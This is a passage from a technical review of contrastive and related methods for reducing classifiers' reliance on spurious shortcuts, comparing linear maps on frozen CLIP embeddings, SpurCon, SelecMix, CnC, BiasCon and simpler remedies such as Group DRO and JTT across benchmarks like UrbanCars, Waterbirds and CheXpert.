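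They had a larger effect on heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the prediction. On the ResNet-50's worst group, the score for how well the map matched the bird's location was 0.13 with CLIP's own loss, 0.50 with prompts and 0.59 with attribute labels. But zero-shot CLIP scored 0.48 and classified only 44.9% of that group correctly, so a heat map centred on the bird doesn't guarantee a correct answer. All the trained models also depended on group labels in the validation set, because Yang and colleagues stopped training at the highest worst-group accuracy there.

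### The most similar images of different classes

Naming the shortcut only works if a person or a language model can guess it. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the distances between frozen embeddings to find pairs of images that share a bias, so it needs neither a name for the shortcut nor a text encoder.

They first measure the similarity of frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings on UrbanCars, where the background and an object beside the car are both shortcuts. Two images of cars of the same class on the same kind of background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowers it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowers it to 0.584. The background therefore affects the similarity between two images almost as much as the class does.

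These averages are close, but the extremes differ more. The next table shows what the urban car and the country car in a pair have in common, as percentages of all pairs and of the few pairs whose similarity exceeds a high threshold.

| The two cars share | All 16 million pairs | The 986 most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut | 81.9 | 5.2 |
| Background only | 8.6 | 35.2 |
| Object only | 8.6 | 12.1 |
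| Both | 0.9 | 47.6 |
| At least one | 18.1 | 94.8 |

The figures for all pairs are what chance would produce if each shortcut matched the class 95% of the time. Pairs that share both shortcuts are about 50 times as common among the most similar pairs as among all pairs, while pairs that share only the object are 1.4 times as common. The threshold therefore selects background pairs more readily than object pairs.

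The selection also contains only about 935 of the about 2.9 million pairs that share at least one shortcut. The method needs these few pairs to represent the rest well enough for training.

This selection has an advantage over CnC's, which can mistakenly pull together images with the same shortcut. A wrongly selected pair here still contains images of different classes, so pushing them apart is consistent with the labels. The measurement also supports using nearest neighbours as negatives in contrastive adapters, and SupCon's emphasis on hard negatives, at least when the shortcut strongly affects the frozen embeddings.

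### One linear map and two hinge losses

Let $x_i$ be the frozen, normalised embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ its class. The method selects two sets of pairs before training starts:

$$\mathcal{P}=\{(i,j): y_i\ne y_j,\; x_i\cdot x_j>\tau_{\text{push}}\},\qquad \mathcal{Q}\subseteq\{(i,j): y_i=y_j,\; x_i\cdot x_j<\tau_{\text{pull}}\}.$$

$\mathcal{P}$ contains pairs of very similar images from different classes, and $\mathcal{Q}$ contains pairs of dissimilar images from the same class. Here $\tau$ is a similarity threshold, not a temperature. To build $\mathcal{Q}$, the method picks one random partner for each image and limits the number of pairs so that $\mathcal{Q}$ is about as large as $\mathcal{P}$.

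The only thing it trains on these pairs is a square matrix $W$, which starts as the identity and so initially changes nothing. For CLIP ViT-L/14, $W$ has about 590,000 entries, compared with roughly 300 million weights in the encoder. The new embeddings and their similarities are

$$z_i=\frac{Wx_i}{\lVert Wx_i\rVert},\qquad s_{ij}=z_i\cdot z_j,$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}}\big[s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}}\big]_+\;+\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{Q}}\big[m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij}\big]_+ .$$

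The brackets $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replace negative values with zero, which makes each term a *hinge loss*. Suppose the threshold for pushing is 0.9 and the margin $m_{\text{push}}$ is 0.4. A selected pair with a similarity of 0.95 then adds 0.55 to the sum, and the loss pushes the two images apart until their similarity reaches 0.4. In SupCon, by contrast, how strongly the loss pushes or pulls a pair depends on the other images in the batch.

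The loss has no term that specifically pulls together same-class images with different attributes. Mertia and colleagues expect most pairs in $\mathcal{Q}$ to share the usual shortcut, because most images have it, and they see this set mainly as a way to keep each class together. Some pairs in $\mathcal{Q}$ differ in the attribute, but the paper gives no breakdown like the one for $\mathcal{P}$.

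After training $W$, they fit a linear classifier on the new embeddings. Apart from the normalisation, the result is equivalent to a linear classifier on the original embeddings, since $v\cdot(Wx)=(W^{\top}v)\cdot x$ for any weights $v$. The map helps by changing which linear classifier the fitting procedure finds. If it works, the original embeddings already contained a direction that separated the classes without relying so much on the shortcut.

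### Results on UrbanCars

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last three columns show accuracy on the worst group among those where the background, the object or both contradict the class. PRISM removes shortcuts described in text, and SEM changes only the prompt embeddings used in zero-shot classification.

| Method | Overall | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
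| Linear classifier on frozen CLIP | 81.2 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 38.7 |
| PRISM, shortcuts guessed by a language model | 61.5 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 3.2 |
| PRISM, true shortcuts named | 67.9 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 17.7 |
| SEM, zero-shot | 78.6 | 69.4 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| Linear map, zero-shot | 89.8 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 81.2 |
| Linear map, linear classifier | 90.6 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 81.2 |

The map raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 38.71% to 81.18% when both shortcuts were misleading. PRISM was less accurate than the untreated embeddings even when Mertia and colleagues gave it the true shortcuts. They attribute this to overlap between the directions that CLIP's text encoder assigns to background and object, which have a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one direction can leave part of the other and increase the classifier's reliance on it.

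The single-run percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/62, which suggests that the test has only 62 images per group. One image would then change the result by 1.6 points. The gain of 42.5 points is far too large to come from a few images, but smaller differences deserve less confidence. The untreated linear classifier's overall accuracy is 81.2% in the main table but 83.9% in the supplement, although the other three figures match.

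The zero-shot result is less certain. The main table gives 81.2% as the average of three runs, with a spread of 2.3 points, but a single run in the supplement reached only 66.1%.

The ablation shows how much the two parts of the loss depend on each other. All figures are the accuracy (%) of a linear classifier when both shortcuts are misleading.

| Loss | With margins | Without margins |
|---|---|---|
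| Push only | 48.39 | 58.06 |
| Pull only | 6.45 | 61.29 |
| Both | 83.87 | 79.03 |

With margins, pushing alone improved on the untreated 38.71%, while pulling alone made the result far worse. This makes sense if most of the pulled pairs share the usual shortcuts and nothing stops the classes from moving together. But without margins, pulling alone did better than pushing alone. That doesn't fit this explanation, and the paper doesn't discuss it. The combination clearly works better than either part, but we can't tell from the ablation what each part does on its own.

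The choice of encoder matters too. The supplement repeats the test with two other encoders: SigLIP, which was also trained on images and text, and DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. When both shortcuts were misleading, the map raised SigLIP's accuracy from 62.9% to 87.1%, but DINOv3's only from 80.7% to 83.9%, a gain of two images. Without the map, DINOv3 was about as accurate as CLIP was with it. Training the whole network can also give higher accuracy. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports worst-group accuracies of up to 94.1% on UrbanCars for non-contrastive methods with a ResNet-50, though its test set may not be the same.

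The map separated the classes more clearly in the training images. Before training, an image that broke a correlation lay on average 47% of the way from its own class towards the other, measured along the direction that separates the classes; after training, it lay 11% of the way. The average similarity between cars of different classes fell from 0.551 to 0.421, and that between cars of the same class rose from 0.626 to 0.792.

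### Did the validation images have attribute labels?

Mertia and colleagues chose the method's two thresholds and two margins separately for each dataset, using a held-out validation set. They describe the method as free of attribute annotations, which is true of the training procedure. But they don't state which measure they used to compare settings, or whether the validation images had attribute labels.

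If Mertia and colleagues used worst-group accuracy, as Zhang and Ré did, the method avoids attribute labels only in training, like CnC.

In the supplement, a broad range of thresholds gave results within a few points of the best on every dataset, and results varied most where the thresholds selected very few pairs. A user without attribute labels might therefore do reasonably well with a rough choice, but would still need some way to find that range.

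### BAR, BFFHQ and Waterbirds

Mertia and colleagues also tested the map on three datasets that each have a single shortcut: BAR, BFFHQ (where the class is age and the shortcut is gender) and Waterbirds. On BAR and BFFHQ, they varied the share of bias-conflicting images in the training data, which shows how much the method depends on them. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) with a linear classifier.

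| Dataset, share of bias-conflicting images | Frozen CLIP | PRISM | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 78.0 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| BFFHQ, 1% | 82.8 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| BFFHQ, 2% | 87.6 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| BFFHQ, 5% | 92.0 | 92.8 | 95.9 |
| BAR, 1% | 70.4 | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| BAR, 5% | 78.9 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| Waterbirds, 5% | 73.7 | 64.8 | 80.0 |

The map improved on the frozen embeddings in every case, but by only 3 to 13 points outside UrbanCars, where it gained 42. Its lead over PRISM on BAR is 1.4 points at both settings, which is a single image, since the BAR percentages are multiples of 1/71. On BFFHQ, PRISM's guessed description of the shortcut was usable, so a method that finds the shortcut without text had less room to improve on it.

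In zero-shot classification on BFFHQ, SEM reached 88.4% at every setting because it doesn't use the training images. The map reached 88.0% when 0.5% of the training images were bias-conflicting and 95.5% when 5% were. The map needs bias-conflicting images because every pair with a shared shortcut contains at least one.

On Waterbirds, the linear map scores 80.0%, or 82.0% with zero-shot classification. Contrastive adapters score 86.9%, and Yang and colleagues got 89.7% by fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss. They used the same version of CLIP, so the encoder doesn't explain their higher score, although they did train its projection layers. The linear map's main advantage therefore seems to be on data with several shortcuts, which only one benchmark here covers.

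### Pairs from the same patient

In medical images, the shortcut is often a sign of treatment. A chest tube treats a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a classifier can rely on the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet. In the CheXpert X-rays that *SpurCon* uses, medical devices appear in 96% of the training scans with pneumothorax and in 1.3% of those without any finding.

*SpurCon* requires an expert to identify the shortcut and label ten images from each combination of class and attribute. It averages the frozen embeddings of the labelled images for each attribute value, then assigns every other image the value whose average is most similar to that image's embedding.

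The method trains a small projection head on the frozen embeddings, using a version of SupCon that divides the anchor's positives into three sets:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{j\in P_k(i)}\log p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of the anchor's total similarity that goes to the positive $j$, calculated as in SupCon, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of the set $P_k$. The three sets are:

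- $P_1$ contains images with the anchor's class and identifier (patient or bird species) but a different attribute value, and has a weight of 4.
- $P_2$ contains images that share all three, and has a weight of 2.
- $P_3$ contains the remaining images of the class, and has a weight of 1.

For pneumothorax, $P_1$ could pair a scan taken before a chest tube was inserted with one taken afterwards. The loss averages within each set, so a lone positive in $P_1$ receives 4/7 of the total weight, however many other positives the batch contains. In ordinary SupCon, one positive among a hundred would receive 1%.

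The table shows worst-group and then average test accuracy, in per cent. ISIC 2020 is a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which the shortcut is a ruler beside the lesion. The method in the second row gives more weight to rare groups, using the same estimated attribute labels as *SpurCon*.

| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on frozen embeddings | 58.1 / 89.0 | 35.6 / 63.9 | 0.0 / 98.2 |
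| The same with group weights | 79.4 / 88.6 | 71.0 / 80.0 | 58.6 / 74.8 |
| Contrastive adapters | 77.7 / 86.1 | 50.8 / 67.2 | 24.6 / 68.3 |
| *SpurCon* | 87.1 / 94.5 | 73.0 / 80.7 | 65.0 / 80.3 |

On CheXpert, the group weights raised worst-group accuracy by 35 points, and *SpurCon* added only 2 more. *SpurCon* also used group weights for its final classifier on both medical datasets, so the estimated labels seem to matter more on those datasets than the contrastive loss. The loss may have contributed more on Waterbirds, where *SpurCon* led by 8 points without these weights. But species labels, which determine whether a bird is a waterbird, are more detailed than the class labels other methods use.

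ISIC 2020 provides less evidence about shortcuts. Benign lesions make up 98.2% of its test images, so a classifier would match the first row by calling every lesion benign. Rulers appear in about 13% of benign and 24% of malignant training images, a much weaker correlation than in CheXpert. The main difficulty is that malignant lesions are rare, and the smallest test group has only 27 images.

The comparison with contrastive adapters is also uneven on the medical data, because *SpurCon* used BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical images, while the adapters used ordinary CLIP. On Waterbirds, the adapters' 77.7% is also lower than the 83.7% and 86.9% that Zhang and Ré report, with a spread of 4.8 points between runs.

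An ablation on synthetic images with known attribute labels tests the weights more directly. Worst-group accuracy was 61.2% with SupCon, 60.3% with equal weights for the three sets, 78.5% with extra weight on $P_1$ alone and 80.7% with the full ordering. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the extra weight on $P_1$, the pairs that differ only in the shortcut. The large gain is surprising because equal weights already give $P_1$ a third of the total when a batch contains such pairs.

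The method tolerates some errors in the expert's labels. On ISIC 2020, worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 64.0% when 10% of these labels were wrong and to 58.9% when 20% were, about the same as logistic regression with group weights. Errors added to the estimated labels did more harm, lowering worst-group accuracy to 54.7% when 20% were wrong, probably because averaging the labelled examples no longer evened out the mistakes.

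## When does it fail?

These contrastive losses need pairs of images that share a class but differ in the spurious attribute. They fail when the training set has too few such pairs or when the method picks the wrong pairs. Even a loss that removes the attribute's influence can make the classifier worse if the classifier starts relying on another shortcut or if the attribute carried useful information.

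### Too few images that break the correlation

If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, BiasCon has no positives. CnC has none either, because a first network that relies on the ground classifies every training image correctly and so gives all the cows the same prediction. Attribute labels wouldn't help, since they would only repeat the class labels. The proof by Lin and colleagues implies that no method can solve this case without extra assumptions or extra data. A single missing group does less harm. PruSC still worked when its training set had no malignant lesions with a coloured patch but had benign lesions both with and without one.

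BiasCon's gains can shrink even when the training set still has many bias-conflicting images. The table shows accuracy (%) on such images for four tasks that Hong and Yang tried. BiasBal is their classification loss, which doesn't use pairs. The UTKFace tasks classify gender, and each gender has ten times as many images with its usual attribute value as with the other value.

| Task and spurious attribute | Smallest training group | Ordinary training | BiasCon | BiasBal |
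|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, heavy makeup; gender | 163 men with heavy makeup | 55.2 | 61.3 | 57.5 |
| UTKFace, gender; age | 134 women aged 20 or over | 46.5 | 61.7 | 76.7 |
| UTKFace, gender; race | 435 non-white men | 79.1 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| CelebA, blond hair; gender | 1,098 blond men | 59.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |

BiasCon scored about 61% on the two tasks whose smallest group has fewer than 200 images, and 85% or more on the other two. But the number of images can't be the whole explanation, because BiasBal did 15 points better than BiasCon on the age task with the same 134 women, and CnC reached 88.5% on Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images.

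Heavy makeup seems to be hard for every method. The best result, 63.5%, came from combining BiasCon with BiasBal and varied a lot between runs. Whether makeup counts as "heavy" is a matter of judgement, so some of the 163 labels may be unreliable.

In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) found a similar limit for EnD, even though EnD had the true attribute labels. With 0.5% bias-conflicting images, EnD reached an unbiased accuracy of 22.5% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 23.3% for ordinary training, and 56.5% on BFFHQ, compared with 56.2%. Even with 5% bias-conflicting images on Corrupted CIFAR-10, EnD was only 3 points ahead. Better tuning might have helped, because EnD is sensitive to its settings and Hwang and colleagues ran the competing methods with default settings.

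Oversampling the exceptions is one remedy, but it can't add variety. SelecMix instead makes new images by blending existing ones:

1. For each image in a batch, it picks a partner. This is either the same-class image that seems least similar in the spurious attribute, or the image of another class that seems most similar in it. CnC would use such partners as positives and negatives.
2. It blends the two images pixel by pixel, giving the partner at least half the weight.
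3. It labels the blend with the partner's class and trains an ordinary classifier on the result.

SelecMix blends each image with a partner. Since most images are bias-aligned, the partner is usually bias-conflicting, and so is the blend. With 0.5% bias-conflicting images, SelecMix reached 38.1% accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 71.6% on BFFHQ, compared with 33.3% and 64.8% for FairKL. The comparison is rough because Hwang and colleagues report each method's best accuracy during training, and identifying that best point requires data that nobody would have in practice.

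### Wrong guesses of the attribute

Zhang and colleagues tested how errors in CnC's first stage affect it. On their five-colour version of Colored MNIST, they replaced the first network's predictions with the true colours, then changed each colour label at random with a fixed probability. They also gave JTT these labels.

The last column of the table is calculated, not measured. For a correctly labelled anchor in its usual colour, it gives the share of CnC's positives that actually have the anchor's colour, assuming the random labels are spread evenly over the five colours.

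| Probability of a random label | CnC, worst group (%) | JTT, worst group (%) | Positives that share the anchor's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 0% |
| 1% | 76.5 | 70.2 | 61% |
| 10% | 61.3 | 53.8 | 94% |
| 25% | 53.2 | 43.6 | 98% |

Only 0.5% of the digits have an unusual colour, so even a low error rate produces more false exceptions than real ones. At an error probability of 1%, most of CnC's positives are already wrong, yet worst-group accuracy falls by only 4 points, probably because a wrong positive still belongs to the anchor's class. Pulling it closer agrees with the class labels and only dilutes the useful pairs. Even at 25%, about 2.3% of the positives differ in colour from the anchor, compared with 0.5% in SupCon, which may be why CnC's worst-group accuracy stays well above ERM's 0.0%.

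CnC's lead over JTT grew from 2 points to almost 10, but the results at 25% varied by about 7 points between runs. The test is also mild because the errors are random. A real first network is more likely to make the same mistake on many similar images, such as birds that are hard to see against their background.

Hong and Yang ran a comparable test on SoftCon. They gave the limited network 7×7-pixel filters instead of 1×1 filters, so that it could detect a digit's strokes as well as its background colour. They trained three such networks at different correlations and measured how often each predicted the class associated with the colour. The networks did so 53.0%, 34.7% and 21.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The table shows SoftCon's unbiased accuracy (%) on Biased MNIST with each network.

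| Correlation | Ordinary training | SoftCon, one-pixel network | SoftCon, 53.0% network | SoftCon, 34.7% network | SoftCon, 21.4% network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 11.8 | 65.0 | 47.8 | 41.3 | 43.2 |
| 99.7% | 57.2 | 88.6 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.5 |
| 99.5% | 74.5 | 93.1 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 68.9 |
| 99% | 88.9 | 95.2 | 91.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| 95% | 97.1 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 92.0 |
| 90% | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

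SoftCon's advantage with the worst limited network holds only at the strongest correlation, 99.9%. Its accuracy there was 43.2%, well above earlier methods, which is why Hong and Yang call it robust. At 99.7%, SoftCon with the same network was about as accurate as ordinary training and less accurate than ReBias, which reached 65.8%. At 99.5% and below, SoftCon did worse than ordinary training with either of the two weaker networks. Some of the gain at 99.9% may also come from SoftCon's changes to brightness and saturation, which don't depend on the limited network.

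Hong and Yang suspect that the contrastive loss does harm when correlations are weaker because its weight stays high even when its distances are unreliable. They suggest using a small validation set with attribute labels to choose the weight, which would give up part of the method's advantage.

The spurious attribute is also harder to infer when it correlates weakly with the class, because learning it then helps a network less during training. On synthetic data, Hwang and colleagues found that LfF's auxiliary network identified the attribute with 77.4% accuracy when 0.5% of the images were bias-conflicting, but only 55.6% when 5% were. A weaker correlation leaves more useful pairs for the contrastive loss but makes them harder to find.

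SelecMix tries to avoid this problem with a contrastive loss that strengthens the shortcut in its auxiliary network. If $p_{ij}$ is the positive $j$'s share of the anchor's total similarity, as in SupCon, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GSC}}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\hat p_{ij}^{\,q}\,\log p_{ij},$$

where $\hat p_{ij}$ has the same value as $p_{ij}$ but training treats it as a constant. Hwang and colleagues set $q$ to 0.7. In the first section's invented batch, the cow on grass has a share of 0.73 and the cow on sand 0.0007, so their weights are 0.80 and 0.006. The loss almost ignores the pair that would teach the network to disregard the ground. On the same synthetic data, this network identified the attribute with 95.5% accuracy at 0.5% bias-conflicting images and 87.3% at 5%.

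It did much worse on real faces. On BFFHQ, where the attribute is gender, its accuracy was only 59.1%. On UTKFace, SelecMix improved on ordinary training by 0.1 to 2.9 points in four tasks, while LfF and disentangled feature augmentation were 4 to 11 points worse than ordinary training in all four. These two methods aren't contrastive, but they also assume that a network learns the shortcut first. Hwang and colleagues warn that their own method could increase reliance on the shortcut where this assumption is false, and that nobody knows how to check the assumption in advance.

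### Several shortcuts at once

Removing one shortcut can make a classifier rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect with UrbanCars, a dataset made by pasting cars and other objects onto backgrounds. An urban car might appear in an alley beside a fire hydrant, and a country car on a forest road beside a cow. Natural images can also contain more than one shortcut, as in the paper's example of ImageNet's volleyball class, where both the background and a co-occurring object are shortcuts.

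Li and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy does not show whether a method has reduced reliance on one spurious cue while increasing reliance on another, because it usually describes only the images in which both cues are misleading. They therefore report the drop in accuracy for each cue separately and for both together.

Many existing remedies reportedly reduce reliance on one spurious attribute but increase reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* finds this for JTT on UrbanCars. JTT closed the background gap, but its accuracy dropped by 16.4 points when the co-occurring object was misleading, compared with 10.1 for ERM. *Inference Dynamics* gives the test set size as 1,000 images, of which about 250 should have only a misleading object. The 6.3-point difference would then correspond to about 16 images, which is a moderate effect on a small sample.

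The other experiment by Li and colleagues uses ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark and classifiers learn to associate the mark with cartons. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% overall but rose by 40 points on cartons. A network trained on images with altered textures, which should reduce its reliance on texture, gained 52 points on cartons. The 12-point difference is only six images, since ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so it is weak evidence that one shortcut replaced another. The network trained on altered textures also lost less overall accuracy than the ordinary one, 17.3 points instead of 26.7.

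Reducing a classifier's reliance on one spurious cue can lower its accuracy on images where another cue is misleading. *Peel, Don't Whack* explains this with a linear model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the score of the correct class. Suppose the car itself contributes 3, the background 2 and another object in the image 4. When only the object is misleading, the score is $3+2-4=1$ and the classifier is right. If training removes the background's influence, the score falls to $3-4=-1$ and the classifier is wrong, because the background no longer offsets the misleading object. When both cues are misleading, the same change improves the score from −3 to −1, though the classifier is still wrong. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower the accuracy of other groups.

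*Peel, Don't Whack* tested the prediction on photographs by adding a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut and randomising the background, the watermark or both in the training images. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

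The effect was far larger in a test on small images of cats and dogs with eight added shortcuts. Randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

None of these experiments uses a contrastive debiasing loss, but such a loss should be vulnerable for the same reason. Suppose BiasCon or CnC has correct labels for the background in UrbanCars but none for the object. An urban car's positives are urban cars on country backgrounds, 95% of which have an urban object. CnC's negatives are country cars on urban backgrounds, only 5% of which have an urban object. The object therefore still separates positives from negatives almost perfectly, even though the background no longer does, so the loss rewards the encoder for relying on the object.

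Methods that choose pairs by more than one cue do better. Both *Sebra*'s ranking and Mertia and colleagues' linear map on frozen CLIP embeddings reduced all three drops on UrbanCars. Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, needs no attribute labels, but it uses altered images for each known shortcut, so someone has to list the shortcuts first.

### Mislabelled images

Methods that search for exceptions also tend to select images with wrong class labels, such as a landbird on land labelled "waterbird". CnC pulls this image towards waterbirds on water, which differ from it in both class and background, and pushes it away from other landbirds on land, which match it in both. A wrong label is therefore more harmful than a wrong guess of the attribute, after which CnC still pulls together images of the same class and pushes apart images of different classes.

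Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of label noise using Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, with 1% bias-conflicting images. They gave random labels to 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training images. Both datasets have ten classes, so a random label is wrong nine times out of ten. When 1% of the labels are random, there are almost as many mislabelled images as genuine bias-conflicting ones, and at 5% there are about 4.5 times as many.

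SelecMix remained more accurate than the methods it was compared with. The SelecMix paper attributes this to blending, which earlier work had found to make training more robust in general. However, SelecMix doesn't detect wrong labels, so if it picks a mislabelled partner, the blend inherits the wrong label. The experiment doesn't show how CnC or BiasCon would have performed.

Mislabelled images tend to come last in *Sebra*'s ranking, so a user could inspect the end of the ranking by hand before training. Deleting these images automatically would also remove the real exceptions to the spurious correlation, which are the data the method needs most.

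### Lower average accuracy

A classifier that stops using a helpful cue becomes less accurate on the images where the cue was right. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, CnC's average accuracy was about 6 points lower than ERM's on Waterbirds and 5 points lower on CelebA.

CnC reduced average accuracy most on CivilComments, a text dataset where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions one of eight demographic identities. Average accuracy dropped from 92.1% to 81.7%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.9%. JTT had about the same worst-group accuracy, 69.3%, with an average of 91.1%, so most of CnC's drop in average accuracy wasn't necessary to help the worst group.

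Errors in the inferred attribute explain part of the loss on images. Using true attribute labels recovered about a quarter of it on Waterbirds and half on CelebA.

CnC's encoder seems to have kept its information about the class. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues estimated this information at 0.356 with CnC and 0.359 with SupCon, although SupCon's average accuracy was 5.9 points higher. Their estimate for the background was 0.002 with CnC and 0.484 with SupCon, so CnC's classifier apparently could no longer use the background to classify typical images. CnC's balanced batches may also have made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often, which lowers average accuracy when landbirds carry most of the test weight.

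A classifier that stops relying on shortcuts can lose a lot of accuracy when the class itself is hard to recognise. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, an ordinary network classifying cats and dogs was 99.2% accurate on images with the same mix of four added shortcuts as the training set. The animals alone allowed an accuracy of only about 73%.

Unbiased accuracy can rise while accuracy on bias-aligned images falls, so a rise doesn't establish Hong and Yang's claim that BiasCon doesn't hurt accuracy on bias-aligned images. If unbiased accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, their results imply the figures below. The last column gives the share of bias-conflicting images above which BiasCon makes fewer errors overall than ordinary training.

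| Task and spurious attribute | Bias-aligned, ordinary training (%) | Bias-aligned, BiasCon (%) | Break-even share of bias-conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair; gender | 99.0 | 94.9 | 14% |
| CelebA, heavy makeup; gender | 96.8 | 93.7 | 34% |
| UTKFace, gender; race | 95.7 | 91.8 | 29% |
| UTKFace, gender; age | 98.1 | 89.7 | 36% |

If 5% of the images in use were exceptions, as in the Waterbirds training set, ordinary training would produce fewer errors than BiasCon on all four tasks. BiasCon would still be preferable if errors on the rare groups were more serious, or if nobody knew how common those groups would be.

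### An attribute that helps to define the class

Suppose someone who wants to tell cows from camels treats horns as a spurious attribute. BiasCon would pull horned and hornless cows together, and the encoder would learn to ignore a feature that distinguishes the two animals. The harm would depend on whether the remaining features were enough to tell them apart. Horns partly fail the test by Bahng and colleagues, since adding them to a camel makes the image less clearly a camel.

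The estimates for CnC on Waterbirds show no sign that the embeddings lost information about the class, and on CelebA the embeddings contained slightly more class information with CnC than with SupCon. But the spurious attributes in these datasets, background and gender, are largely separate from the features that define the classes.

Age and gender in UTKFace may overlap more. Features such as beards indicate gender in adults but not in children, so an encoder trained to place men and boys together is less likely to keep those features. BiasCon's accuracy on bias-aligned images fell most on this task, by 8 points. By the same calculation, accuracy fell by 17 points with BiasBal, which doesn't use pairs, so the drop isn't specific to pair-based losses.

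*Peel, Don't Whack* reports the closest controlled experiment, but it uses edited images instead of a contrastive loss. Some of the edits to watermarked Waterbirds images were deliberately faulty, replacing the bird with one of the other class but keeping the original label. This trains the network to treat the bird as irrelevant. When training randomised only the background and 5% of the edits were faulty, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, and the share of swapped images that the network classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%.

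The linear model gives a rough limit for such errors. If the class feature is perfectly reliable and one shortcut remains, the share of faulty edits must stay below the share of images where that shortcut doesn't match the class. For a watermark that matches the class 90% of the time, the limit would be 10%. In the experiment, the method failed at a lower rate of faulty edits. Only after seeing this failure did *Peel, Don't Whack* derive a corrected formula that accounts for the unequal class sizes, which gives a limit of 3%. With both shortcuts randomised, the corrected limit is 21%.

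The training objective in these runs included a term that makes the predictions for an image and its edited copy agree, much as a contrastive loss pulls a positive pair together. When 10% of the edits were faulty, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with this term and 96.9% without it. Pulling images together therefore seems to worsen the damage from faulty edits when the paired images differ in something that matters for the class.

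Automatic checks may miss such errors. When *Peel, Don't Whack* trained a network to propose edits, the network painted over the object, and a CLIP-based check still accepted 79% to 92% of these edits. Auditing a small sample worked better in the watermark experiment. All 50 sampled bird swaps were faulty, so the procedure discarded that type of edit. A user of CnC or SoftCon could similarly check, before training, that a few dozen of the chosen positives differ only in ways that shouldn't affect the class.

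## Does it do better than simpler remedies?

A contrastive method needs a rule for choosing pairs, a second loss with its own settings, and usually a full training run for the encoder. Simpler remedies change only how much each image counts in training or the classifier's final layer.

### The simpler remedies

Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, replaces ERM's average loss with the average loss of the worst group:

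$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. In practice, training gives more weight to the groups that currently have a high loss. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, but they can dominate an update if the network does worst on them. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. It also needs strong regularisation, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss left to reduce in any group.

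JTT needs no attribute labels on the training images. Its second network counts each image in the set $E$, which its first network misclassified, $\lambda$ times:

$$\sum_{i\notin E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Unlike CnC's loss, this one treats each image separately and never compares a waterbird on land with one on water.

Data balancing gives all groups the same influence, either by drawing rare groups more often (resampling) or by multiplying their loss (reweighting). Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, place ERM and balancing on one scale. If a share $\alpha$ of a class has a certain attribute value and there are $A$ possible values, training behaves as if that share were

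$$\alpha+k\left(\frac{1}{A}-\alpha\right).$$

ERM with balanced classes corresponds to $k=0$, and ERM with balanced groups to $k=1$. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of their class ($\alpha = 0.05$), so $k=1$ raises their share to 50% and $k=1.5$ raises it to 72.5%. GERNE, the paper's own method, allows values of $k$ above 1. It computes the loss on a batch with the original correlation and on a batch with a weaker one, then extrapolates from the first through the second.

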